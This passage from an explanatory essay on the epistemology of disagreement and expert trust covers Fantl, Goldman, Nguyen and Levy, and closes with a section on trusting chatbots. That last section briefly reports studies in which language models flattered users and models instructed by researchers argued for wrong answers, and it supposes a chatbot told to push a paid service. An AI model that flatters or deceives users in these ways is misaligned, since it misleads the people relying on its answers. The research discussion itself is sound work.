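Kelly also argued that people should keep their judgements about particular cases when these conflict with general principles. Moore's claim to know about the pencil is such a judgement, while Russell's assumption about induction is a principle. This part of Kelly's view is more disputed. *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* (Pickavance 2011) argues that his case against scepticism fails, although its title grants that sceptics will almost never win, which is most of what Moore wanted.

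### Knowing that an argument is misleading

Hardly anyone disputes that the novice should reject 1 = 2. Fantl thinks the same can hold for controversial questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism or whether the Holocaust happened. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" to somebody who has spent a reasonable time on it, finds every step compelling, and has at most a vague hunch about where it goes wrong. He claims that someone who knows something can find an argument against it apparently flawless, remain fully confident, and still know it.

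John Stuart Mill held the opposite view. He wrote that someone who can't refute the reasons on the other side "has no ground for preferring either opinion" and should suspend judgement. Fantl's argument against this has four steps:

1. If a layperson knows something controversial, there could easily be an apparently flawless argument against it. Clever people want to produce one, and they will often use methods that the layperson can't evaluate.
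2. The layperson can know the claim even though such an argument could easily exist. Otherwise, people who can't answer Zeno's ancient arguments that motion is impossible wouldn't know that things move.
3. If people's knowledge survives the fact that such an argument could easily exist, it will sometimes survive their meeting one, because they should hardly be surprised.
4. Laypeople do know some controversial things, so they sometimes know them even after meeting an apparently flawless argument to the contrary.

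Fantl illustrates the third step, which is the important one, with a scene from *The Lord of the Rings*. Sam Gamgee looks into a magic mirror, sees the destruction of his home, and wants to go back. Galadriel points out that when he chose to stay with his master, he knew such things might well be happening. He learned little from seeing them that he hadn't already allowed for. Fantl qualifies the claim with "sometimes" because a person may barely know something, so that any good counterargument would destroy the knowledge. An argument may also contain evidence that the person had no reason to expect.

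According to Fantl, people are most likely to retain their knowledge when the counterargument relies on a kind of evidence they can't reliably judge and their own belief rests on a kind they can. One of his examples is psychic powers. Researchers have combined the results of many controlled studies and reported evidence that such powers exist, and a layperson may be unable to fault the statistics. But it may seem obvious to them that nobody can read minds, and Fantl thinks this impression may sum up a lifetime of experience. The layperson can reasonably trust it more than their own ability to find a statistical error.

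Oddly, this means that knowing less about statistics can help a person keep their knowledge. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur helps in this way. People who are wrong can follow the same reasoning. A mother whose son stopped talking soon after a vaccination may feel able to judge what she saw but not the epidemiology. Fantl can answer that his argument doesn't apply to her, since vaccines don't cause autism and nobody can know something false. That is correct, but it doesn't help the mother, whose position seems to her the same as that of the person who doubts psychic powers. Her weakness is that one child's history can't show what caused the change, and her feeling of competence may hide this from her.

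### The dogmatism paradox

If people can disregard an argument because they know its conclusion is false, it may seem that they can disregard all evidence against anything they know. Gilbert Harman discussed this puzzle in 1973 and credited it to Saul Kripke. In Harman's example, Tom has stolen a book. Suppose that a librarian knows this:

1. The librarian knows that Tom stole the book.
2. If Tom stole it, any evidence that he didn't is misleading.
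3. So the librarian knows that any evidence of Tom's innocence is misleading.
4. People may disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
5. So the librarian may disregard any evidence of Tom's innocence that turns up later.

This would allow anyone who knows something to ignore all future evidence against it. Harman accepts that the librarian knows, for now, that such evidence would be misleading. But new evidence can destroy knowledge. If a video turns up that seems to show Tom in another city on the day of the theft, the librarian may no longer know that Tom stole the book. In that case, the librarian also no longer knows that the video is misleading, and so has no justification for disregarding it.

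Fantl thinks his view is compatible with this solution. The librarian had no reason to expect the video, whereas Fantl is writing about arguments that people should have expected. Suppose Tom hires a good lawyer, who makes an ingenious speech in his defence. The librarian already knew that a good lawyer would make such a speech whether or not Tom was guilty, so hearing it should change the librarian's confidence in his guilt very little.

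### When being convinced tells a person little

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in 2013, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2019) describes learning that he couldn't trust his own reactions to arguments about ancient history. When he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, it seemed obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. The replies to the rebuttals won him back, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

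He escaped by reading other writers with eccentric theories. Their books variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. All of these theories seemed practically proven, but no two of them could be right. If four theories exclude one another, at least three are false. Alexander could therefore tell, without knowing any archaeology, that false arguments about ancient history often convinced him. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe and to ignore arguments against it. (Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for giving up after finding that nothing one does makes a difference.)

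His justification is that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence either way. To state this exactly, let $s$ be the probability that a true claim in some field comes with an argument that seems sound to this hearer, and let $f$ be the same probability for a false claim. If the claim's prior is $h$, then after the hearer meets such an argument its probability should be

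$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument seems sound}) = \frac{hs}{hs + (1-h)f}$$

The table uses a claim with a prior of 1% and assumes that $s$ is 90%.

| How often false claims come with an argument that seems sound to the hearer ($f$) | Probability of the claim after the hearer finds no flaw |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

So how much an argument that seems sound should count depends on how often true claims in that field come with arguments that seem sound to this hearer, compared with false claims. Fantl relies on the same theorem. In the Linda experiments, the same argument for "yes" was about eleven times as likely to persuade people when "yes" was right as when it was wrong, so being persuaded was useful evidence. For Alexander reading about the Bronze Age, the ratio may have been close to one.

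Alexander says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument is right. This goes further than his own reasoning allows, because the formula only justifies staying at his prior, which should be low but not zero.

He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and ignores arguments only in unfamiliar fields that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks that people who usually lose arguments should be much more cautious than he is, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything.

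Fantl also warns that people readily find fault with arguments against their beliefs, including sound ones. If someone would have seen a flaw whether or not the argument was good, seeing one is weak evidence that the argument fails.

### Whether to think a controversy through

Alexander gave up on judging arguments about ancient history because of what he had learned about himself. The philosopher Michael Huemer made a more general case in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He compares three policies for a non-expert facing a public controversy: studying the arguments on all sides and deciding which are best, adopting the view of most experts, or forming no opinion. Huemer thinks the first is rarely the most likely to lead to the truth.

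Experts usually know more of the evidence and have thought about it for longer. Non-experts who study the arguments and end up agreeing with the experts could have reached the same belief with less effort by trusting them, and those who end up disagreeing are probably wrong. When experts are divided, people better placed to judge the arguments have not settled the question, so a non-expert who picks a side is unlikely to do better.

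Huemer's case is an argument, so a reader who strictly followed his advice would ask what most philosophers think of it. This problem is less serious than it looks, because the argument is short and most people can judge its premises about experts. Huemer also seems to undervalue agreement between experts and non-experts. Non-experts who independently reach the experts' conclusion have some reason to be more confident in it, and they may also understand it better.

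Huemer and Fantl both allow people to refuse arguments they can't refute, but Huemer thinks non-experts should then adopt the experts' view, while Fantl thinks amateurs can keep their own. Fantl also thinks an amateur may sometimes still know something that a clever argument has led an expert to stop believing.

A law student commenting on Alexander's essay offers an example that seems to favour Fantl. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed compulsory sterilisation. The student had researched the history of eugenics and found that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. If the decision was appalling, Butler did better by refusing the arguments than his colleagues did by accepting them. But the student, who thinks Butler was wrong about everything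 else, suspects he may just have been lucky. To judge stubbornness as a policy, we would also have to count the cases in which it failed.

### What refusal costs

In 1600, a person who applied Moore's comparison, Alexander's caution or Huemer's deference would probably have refused to believe that the Earth goes round the Sun. Few things seemed more certain than that the ground was still. Most astronomers agreed, including Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the time. He argued that if the Earth moved, the stars should appear to shift over the year, and he could detect no shift. The stars do appear to shift, but too little for anyone to measure reliably until the 1830s.

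It is hard to blame a baker in 1600 for rejecting the argument that the Earth orbits the Sun. Later bakers who deferred to astronomers came to the right view once the astronomers had, so deference only delayed laypeople in reaching the truth. But the astronomers changed their view only because Kepler and Galileo took seriously an argument that most people thought absurd. Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to fall for writers like Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

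*Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* uses the success of science to argue against Moore. Scientific arguments rely on some philosophical assumptions, for instance about when a simpler theory is more likely to be true. If a scientific argument can overturn a common-sense belief, those assumptions must be more credible than that belief. A purely philosophical argument could have equally credible premises, and so could overturn common sense too. This seems right, but scientific arguments usually have an advantage over the sceptic's because they lead to predictions that people can check even if they can't follow the argument.

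Refusing strange arguments also protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. If a believer in astrology and a sceptic both refuse every argument for a conclusion they find strange, neither will persuade the other, and the policy gives them no way to find out which is wrong.

### Telling when refusal is reasonable

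People can find out how well they judge arguments in a field if they later learn who was right. An electrician who accepts a colleague's reasoning about a fault soon sees whether the lights come on. After enough cases, she knows roughly how reliable her sense of being convinced is. Feedback is the best test because it comes closest to measuring $s$ and $f$ directly, but people get almost none on the questions they argue about most, such as religion or the long-term effects of an economic policy. Alexander's method of reading several incompatible theories can partly replace feedback. Someone who finds them all convincing learns to be careful, but someone who finds only one convincing may still have chosen the wrong one.

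A hearer should also consider how the argument reached them. Suppose that only 1 in 100 bad arguments would fool the hearer. In the table above, an argument that seemed sound would then raise the probability of a claim from 1% to 48%. But if an advocate can search through 200 bad arguments for a false claim and present the most convincing one, the chance that at least one would fool the hearer is about 87%, assuming each has an independent chance of doing so. The probability of the claim then stays at about 1%, because the advocate could probably find a convincing argument even if the claim were false.

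Fantl is inclined to discount arguments from biased people but admits he has no decisive reason to, because their motives don't affect the quality of the argument. The calculation suggests a reason, since a motivated advocate will search harder for an argument that this hearer can't fault. But honest advocates also choose their best arguments, so heavy selection is a reason to stay near one's prior, not to believe the opposite of the advocate's claim.

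A hearer can more comfortably refuse an argument if specialists have examined it and remain unconvinced. The hearer needs to know who counts as a specialist, but doesn't need to follow their explanation. A reply alone is not enough, since Velikovsky's defenders had replies too. Silence from specialists is harder to interpret, because they may have ignored the argument as hopeless or never seen it. Hearers who assume that somebody must have an answer to the argument should assume the same about the arguments for their own views. Fantl discusses an example of Ballantyne's in which someone thought carefully about an economic question fifteen years ago and now finds hundreds of later articles on it. The old reasons still seem good, but Ballantyne thinks it is usually no longer rational to rely on them without knowing what those articles contain.

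The stakes should affect what a person does about an argument more than what they believe. Someone who gives a theory about the Bronze Age a 1% chance of being true can ignore it. An engineer who gives a 1% chance to a colleague's argument that a bridge is about to collapse should have the bridge inspected, even though she thinks the colleague is wrong.

But anyone can claim that the stakes are enormous. Pascal's Wager is the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence seems, because the possible reward is infinite. Alexander had heard of one man who became a religious fundamentalist because of it. If a big enough promise or threat could outweigh any doubt, people would have to give in to whoever made the biggest one. When the stakes are high, inspecting the bridge is better than giving in to the argument, because it costs little and shows whether the colleague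 was right.

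## Choosing an authority one cannot check

People who don't trust their own judgement of an argument can turn to experts, but experts sometimes disagree. Suppose a homeowner finds a crack in her wall. A structural engineer called Marsh says that the foundations are sinking and that she should have them underpinned, which means extending them down to firmer ground. Another engineer, Doyle, blames the clay soil, which shrinks in dry summers and swells again in winter, and tells her to leave the wall alone. She can't judge the foundations herself, so she has to decide which engineer to believe.

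Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether novices can reasonably choose between rival experts while remaining novices. The question is an old one. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from somebody who only pretends to be one. The homeowner could try to settle the dispute by studying soil herself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this approach extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that she could use instead:

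- the arguments the experts give and their replies to each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- other experts' opinions of them, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### The arguments exchanged

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if the novice can check it and esoteric if she can't. The homeowner can see that the crack is wider at the top than at the bottom. She can't tell whether a crack of that shape means a corner of the house is sinking, and most claims in the dispute are like this. The engineers' arguments will therefore seldom directly justify her in accepting either conclusion.

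They may still help her indirectly. If Doyle has an answer to each of Marsh's points and Marsh has none to Doyle's, the best explanation may be that Doyle knows more about cracks, which would make him more likely to be right about hers. Hardwig had called a layperson's trust blind because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she can have her own reasons to think one expert has better reasons than the other.

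These reasons are fairly weak. Doyle may simply be better at debating, and Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can seem better informed than an expert who hesitates. People can also easily give bad answers when nobody listening can tell they are bad, as Velikovsky's defenders showed.

### Counting experts

Suppose another engineer now agrees with Marsh. How much this should affect the homeowner depends on how that engineer reached the same opinion. Let $H$ be the claim that the house needs underpinning, $X$ Marsh's statement that it does, and $Y$ the other engineer's agreement. If the homeowner began undecided, the odds she should now give to $H$ are

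$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

If Marsh is right about such cracks 80% of the time, the first fraction is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. The second fraction is the probability that the other engineer agrees with Marsh when Marsh is right, divided by the probability of agreement when he is wrong.

| The other engineer | Second fraction | Probability that the house needs underpinning |
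|---|---|---|
| Has given no opinion | – | 80% |
| Always repeats what Marsh says | 1 ÷ 1 | 80% |
| Repeats it 40% of the time, whether or not it is true | 0.4 ÷ 0.4 | 80% |
| Checks Marsh's reasoning, and agrees with 90% of his correct opinions and 60% of his mistakes | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 | 86% |
| Inspects the house separately and is right 80% of the time | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 | 94% |

Engineers who are as likely to repeat Marsh's mistakes as his correct opinions add no evidence that he is right, even if there are a hundred of them. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* borrows Wittgenstein's example of a person who looks through a stack of identical newspapers and becomes surer of the headline with every copy.

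A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose ten engineers merely repeat Marsh's opinion, while another inspects the house separately and agrees with Doyle. Marsh's side then outnumbers Doyle's by eleven to two, but only three of the opinions are independent, and two of those are on Doyle's side. If each of the three is right 80% of the time, the probability that the house needs underpinning is only 20%. Goldman thinks that a novice can often assume scientists are at least partly independent, because they criticise one another's work. This makes near-unanimity among them good evidence, but a modest majority is much weaker evidence.

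Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about copied opinions is not always true. Nguyen explains the objection using climate science as an example. Most scientists who accept that the climate is changing haven't analysed the data, but trust the specialists who have. Their agreement is still some evidence that the climate is changing if they have good reasons for choosing whom to trust.

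Suppose the homeowner instead thinks Marsh is equally likely to be a good engineer, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. On his word alone, she should be 70% sure that the house needs underpinning. She then learns that a builder who has worked with Marsh for years always follows his advice. If the builder would follow 90% of good engineers and 20% of poor ones in this way, she should now be 83% sure, even though the builder has never seen her house. The formula above can allow for this, because the builder is more likely to follow an engineer whose opinions are correct. Copied opinions can therefore be evidence, as long as the people copying chose carefully whom to copy.

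### Qualifications and interests

Goldman treats a qualification as another form of agreement between experts. Examiners award it when a candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so it is only as reliable as the examiners' own knowledge. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but that their expertise was very doubtful. Qualifications give the homeowner a reason to ignore an unqualified neighbour's opinions about walls, but they don't help her choose between Marsh and Doyle if both have the same ones.

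Learning that Marsh's firm carries out underpinning would help her more. An unreliable engineer who sells underpinning will probably recommend it whatever the state of the wall, so his recommendation is weak evidence that she needs it. Advice against the work would be much more informative, because he would lose money by giving it.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may explain some of this gap, but the companies may also have paid for studies of the drugs they expected to do well. Similarly, Marsh's interest in underpinning doesn't show that he is wrong about this house.

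A novice will find it harder to notice an interest that a whole profession shares. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may get into the habit of exaggerating how well the evidence supports their findings. If everyone in a field does this, asking a second specialist won't reveal it.

### Track records and eclipses

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but it is unclear how she could use them. To find out whether Doyle has usually been right about foundations, the homeowner seems to need the correct answers about foundations, which she lacks.

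His solution is that a novice can sometimes check later what she can't check now. He gives the example of a forecast, made in 2000, that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Someone in 2000 who knows no astronomy can only guess whether this is true. On the day, anyone in Santa Fe can find out by looking at the sky. If astronomers keep getting forecasts like this right, a novice can conclude that they have some way of knowing about eclipses, even if she has no idea what it is.

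Luck is a poor explanation for such a record. Any one place has a total solar eclipse about once in 375 years on average, so a date named at random would have roughly a 1 in 137,000 chance of being right. Goldman makes a similar point about a doctor who picks an effective medicine from the tens of thousands available. Correct answers to yes-or-no questions are weaker evidence, since one guesser in 32 will get five in a row right.

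Track records can also support the other kinds of evidence. If astronomers have predicted eclipses accurately, their opinions of other astronomers deserve some weight, and the people they train probably share much of their knowledge.

The homeowner could ask both engineers for the addresses of former clients. If Doyle told twenty of them to leave their walls alone, she can see whether the walls are still standing. Marsh's record is harder to check, because the houses he underpinned might have been fine without the work. She would need to compare them with similar houses that nobody underpinned. Both engineers could also leave out their failures.

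She may do better to find something visible that the engineers disagree about. If Doyle is right, the crack should narrow over the winter as the clay swells, whereas if Marsh is right, it should stay open or widen. She can mark its ends, measure its width in October and again in March, and learn something about who is right without understanding foundations. But this takes five months, and the house may get worse in the meantime. Goldman notes that a juror listening to two expert witnesses can't even look up their records.

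### Choosing experts who agree with us

Unlike the homeowner, who has no settled opinion about her wall, people usually have opinions about political questions, and these can affect whom they regard as an expert. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman tested this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011) with about 1,500 American adults. They first asked participants about their values. Some favoured equality and collective responsibility, while others favoured authority and individual freedom.

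Participants then imagined that a friend was thinking of reading a book about climate change, nuclear waste or handguns and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. They saw the author's picture and a list of his qualifications, which included a professorship at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They also read an excerpt from the book. The researchers chose at random whether the excerpt described the risk as high or low.

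When the author wrote that climate change was an established danger, people who favoured authority and individual freedom were over 70 percentage points less likely than the egalitarian group to consider him an expert. When the same man, with the same qualifications, wrote that the evidence was unsettled, the egalitarian group were over 50 points less likely to consider him one.

People can reasonably trust an author somewhat less when his claim seems implausible. But if they dismiss every expert they disagree with, they will be left only with experts who share their view. Kahan and colleagues also found that people's values predicted what they thought most scientists believed.

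Nguyen gives the example of a man who believes that the Paleo diet is best and chooses advisers because they believe it too. Each adviser may have reached that opinion independently, but the man learns very little from their agreement, because he would have left out anyone who disagreed.

### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

People can also trust the wrong experts because of the company they keep. Nguyen distinguishes two ways this happens. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from relevant outside sources. In an echo chamber, they may hear from outside sources but have learned to distrust them.

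A bubble can form by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from friends who are professors of aesthetics. They are intelligent and reliable, and they keep him informed about opera and ballet, but he might not hear that his country is sliding into fascism. People choose friends because they like them, and a group chosen that way can easily miss something important. Someone in a bubble has no particular reason to reject outside information, so hearing it may be enough to correct the mistake.

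Echo chambers are harder to correct. Nguyen bases his account on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of American conservative media, including Rush Limbaugh's radio show. They found that Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and gave listeners reasons to distrust anyone who disagreed with him. Listeners could then read any newspaper without believing it.

A leader can even warn followers to expect disagreement. In Nguyen's deliberately silly example, a cult leader teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of all outsiders and will make them call the group a cult. When they do, the prediction comes true, and Nguyen says this gives followers some reason to trust the leader more. That seems too generous, because outsiders would say the same thing if there were no ghosts, so the correct prediction is hardly evidence that the ghosts exist. But the warning can still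 stop the outsiders' denials from counting against the leader.

A conspiracy theory can have a similar effect by changing how people count experts. If someone believes a single group tells all climate scientists what to say, they will treat thousands of partly independent opinions as copies of one. Goldman's reasoning about copies is correct, but they have applied it to scientists who aren't copying.

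Because most people see news from across the political spectrum, some researchers have concluded that bubbles and echo chambers are rare. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, since people can read news that they don't trust. He is right about the distinction, but it means that researchers must measure trust as well as exposure to detect echo chambers. By his own account, they had rarely measured trust.

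Distrust of outsiders is sometimes justified. As Nguyen points out, an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think that most people around them were corrupt and untrustworthy. A cult member may treat outsiders in much the same way, so people can't tell from their pattern of trust alone whether they have trusted the right people.

### Whether people can reasonably reject a consensus

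Levy argues that many people who reject climate science choose their authorities in the same way as people who accept it. His argument has five steps:

1. Lack of knowledge or reasoning ability doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Among American conservatives, those who know more science and reason better are more likely to reject the consensus.
2. Nearly everyone overrates their own reasoning, so overconfidence doesn't explain why some people reject the consensus and others don't.
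3. People on both sides defer to sources who seem competent and benevolent, and they treat shared values as a sign of benevolence.
4. Once an issue becomes political, a scientist who states the consensus appears to be taking a side. To people on the other side, this is a sign that the scientist doesn't have their interests at heart.
5. Liberals therefore end up deferring to the main body of climate scientists, and conservatives to a few dissenters and to people who aren't experts. Each group has used the same method, but the liberals were luckier.

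Levy supports the third step with experiments in which the source mattered more than the content. Israelis and Palestinians judged a peace proposal differently depending on which side they thought had written it. Liberals and conservatives judged welfare policies more by which party supported them than by what the policies contained. Corrections of false claims about Barack Obama's health care reforms worked for both groups when they came from conservatives, who had no political reason to defend the reforms.

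The argument explains how intelligent people can reject a consensus, but doesn't show that they are right to trust the sources they do. Levy took a stronger position, which he described as very different from his earlier view, in his 2022 book *Bad Beliefs*. He argued there that people typically come to reject a consensus through wholly rational processes. Worsnip, in a review of the book, points out that people who deny climate change often know that many others accept it. Levy therefore has to explain why they should give more weight to people who share their politics.

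Levy answers that people with different values may try to exploit laypeople. Worsnip replies that people on their own side may exploit them too, and that an honest person can still be badly wrong. He also notes that someone born into a different family might have had different political allies, and it is hard to see how an accident of birth could make those allies more reliable. If laypeople really can't tell which experts to trust, he thinks they should suspend judgement rather than believe that the consensus is false.

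Worsnip is writing about the book, but his point about honesty also weakens the earlier argument. Shared values are some evidence that a source means well, but very little evidence that the source understands the atmosphere. Similarly, if the homeowner chose Doyle because he votes the same way she does, she might be right that he wouldn't cheat her, but she would still need to know whether he understood clay.

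### What happens when people learn that experts agree

People often don't know how much experts agree. If a television programme invites one doctor who recommends a vaccine and one who doesn't, viewers may conclude that the profession is evenly split.

Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Doctors' Consensus Persistently Increases COVID-19 Vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. They then asked a nationally representative sample of 2,101 people to guess the figure. Nine in ten guessed too low, and the most common guess was 50%. The researchers told about half of the sample, chosen at random, what the doctors had said. Over the next nine months, they regularly asked all the participants whether they had been vaccinated.

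People who received the information were about four percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, and the difference was still there at the end of the nine months. That is roughly one extra vaccination for every 25 recipients. Most people did what they would have done anyway, but the message was short and cheap.

Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested two messages in *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*. Their 10,527 participants were recruited online and were not representative of their countries. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others read the same message plus a statement that most of these scientists consider it a crisis, and a control group read neither.

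The basic message raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who read it gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. Its effect on people's own beliefs about climate change was much smaller, between 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations, which would put the average reader above about 52 to 54% of the control group. The effect on worry was about as small and may have been due to chance. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no difference. Participants answered straight after reading, so the study didn't measure how long the effects lasted.

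Kahan's research suggested that these messages might drive people further apart, because each side could dismiss the experts it disliked. Većkalov and colleagues found no sign of this. The messages worked better for people who leaned to the right or trusted climate scientists less, and these people also tended to start with lower estimates of the consensus. But a person can accept that nearly all climate scientists agree without believing what they say, which probably explains why the messages changed people's estimates of the consensus much more than their beliefs about the climate.

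The climate messages didn't directly increase support for public action, and the study didn't measure what people did afterwards. The Czech experiment provides better evidence that learning about expert agreement can change behaviour, but conditions were favourable. Many people had greatly underestimated how many doctors trusted the vaccines, and those who changed their minds could get a free injection once supplies allowed. People who become more worried about the climate have no single step as simple as getting a vaccine.

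## AI systems as sources to be trusted

The homeowner who has to choose between two engineers could also ask a chatbot. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text from patterns learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Suppose she is already 95% sure that Marsh is right and the house needs underpinning. She uploads photographs of the crack, and the chatbot replies that Doyle is right and she should leave the wall alone. It gives reasons, but she can't judge them any better than she could judge the engineers', so if she accepts the reply, she is relying on her trust in the chatbot.

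Someone deciding whether to trust a human source would ask about the source's competence and benevolence. A chatbot can clearly be more or less competent, although its competence is hard to check. Philosophers disagree about whether benevolence applies to it.

### Competence that changes with the topic and the version

A chatbot that is right about nearly everything a person checks can still be wrong about what they need to know. Suppose 98% of its answers are right on everyday subjects the homeowner knows well, but only 70% on foundations. If she applies the 98% figure to her wall, she should now be about 72% sure that Doyle is right, but with the correct figure of 70% she should be only 11% sure. She is likely to use the wrong figure because she can check the chatbot's answers only on subjects she already knows well.

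Real AI systems are unevenly reliable. Kubsch describes a physicist who worked with an AI system and finished in two weeks a calculation that would have taken months without it. But Kubsch also cites a check showing that when an advanced model drafted research proposals without consulting the literature, 44.5% of its references were invented. In another study, doctors judged unsafe 5 to 13% of the answers that public chatbots gave to patients' questions.

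A single answer can also be partly wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 discussed whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Even when the model defended the correct answer, it repeatedly gave Mount Everest's height at that scale as about 0.15 mm, when the right figure is about 0.04 mm.

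A chatbot's track record may not carry over from one version to the next. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 for three experiments and GPT-5 for the fourth, because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. This is a difference in manner, not accuracy, but people would worry if a human adviser changed that much overnight. A chatbot can change under the same name without its users noticing.

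### Whether a chatbot can be benevolent

Philosophers often distinguish trust from mere reliance. People rely on a thermometer without thinking that it cares about them. *Credible LLMs* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes trusting an adviser as believing they will give good advice for a particular kind of reason, such as caring about the person who asked. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reports a widely held view that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable for what they do. On either account, the homeowner can rely on a chatbot but can't trust it.

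The philosopher Rico Hauswald has considered the arguments for and against "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning AI systems that function as authorities on what to believe, and wants to leave room for the possibility. There is something to be said for this. A sufficiently accurate system could pass Zagzebski's test for an authority, since people would reach the truth more often by accepting its answers than by working things out themselves. (This ignores the question of whether it believes anything.)

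Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that nothing can be an epistemic authority if it can't take responsibility or be held accountable. The title's "bullshit" is the usual term in philosophy for talk produced without regard for whether it is true, and critics say this describes everything a language model writes. In the title of a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines".

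A machine's indifference to the truth doesn't by itself show that it is unreliable. People who don't care about the truth usually get things wrong, so a hearer should avoid relying on them, but a pocket calculator doesn't care either, and its answers are right. Language models differ from calculators because they can produce made-up references and engineers can't explain their reliability in the same way. A hearer should therefore trust a language model on a subject only if it has a record of being right about that subject.

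Other critics also allow AI systems a limited role. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that no AI system can have genuine expertise. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, they accept that a system can hold a weak form of authority in certain contexts. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. A radiologist who signs a report drafted by software accepts that responsibility. Nobody has accepted it for what the chatbot wrote about the homeowner's wall, so on this view the chatbot's words cannot justify her belief.

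The homeowner could agree with all these critics and still find the chatbot useful. But benevolence also matters in practice, because a benevolent source is unlikely to mislead her deliberately. With a chatbot, she can ask whether the people who built it or wrote its instructions are likely to do so. In Bovens and Hartmann's model of testimony, how much a report should raise the hearer's confidence in a claim depends partly on how likely an unreliable source would be to make that claim anyway. If the chatbot on a builder's website has been instructed to recommend underpinning, that probability is close to 1.

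People may find it hard to tell when somebody has instructed a chatbot to argue for wrong answers. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants talked to a language model that the researchers had told to argue for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row. Afterwards, participants rated the likelihood of two explanations on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 5.7 to the model having simply made mistakes and 5.9 to somebody having instructed it to argue for wrong answers.

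### Judging a persona

In June 2026, Kubsch argued that chatbots pose a more basic problem than telling error from deceit. The usual tools for judging a source still work, Kubsch writes, but "nothing real remains for them to grip". People can judge a human speaker by who the speaker is, what they have to gain, and how much a mistake would hurt their reputation. They can also trace a claim back to whoever made it first. A chatbot's answer draws on more sources than the chatbot can name, and no particular person has staked a reputation on it.

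Readers are left to judge the answer by how it is written. Developers train language models partly on what readers prefer, and readers prefer fluent, confident prose, so the models write like a knowledgeable person whether or not the content is right. A person's confidence is some evidence of accuracy, because people who are confidently wrong tend to suffer for it later. Kubsch thinks this is why Mercier's argument that people are hard to fool doesn't carry over to AI. People check sources as well as they did before, but the cues they rely on no longer indicate accuracy.

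Readers who look for a source behind an AI system's answer will imagine one, according to Kubsch. They put together a persona from the tone of the answer and their own ideas about science. Someone who thinks of science as certain and technical may imagine an expert they have no standing to question. Someone from a community that scientists have harmed may imagine a speaker who deserves suspicion, and reject the same answer. Both readers have judged an invented character instead of the content. Kubsch advises readers who can't assess the content to take the claim to someone who can, or to leave the question open.

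Kubsch objects to using a second chatbot to check the first, because the user then faces the same decision about whether to accept the second chatbot's answer. The two chatbots may also have learned from much of the same text. If so, they could share the same mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than that of two engineers who had inspected the same house separately.

Kubsch's argument is mostly theoretical, and he acknowledges that researchers have yet to measure people's vigilance when an AI system is confidently wrong. He also understates how much information users have for judging whether to trust a chatbot. They can consider the reputation and commercial interests of the company that makes it. A chatbot can also build a track record, if users find out when it was right.

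### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

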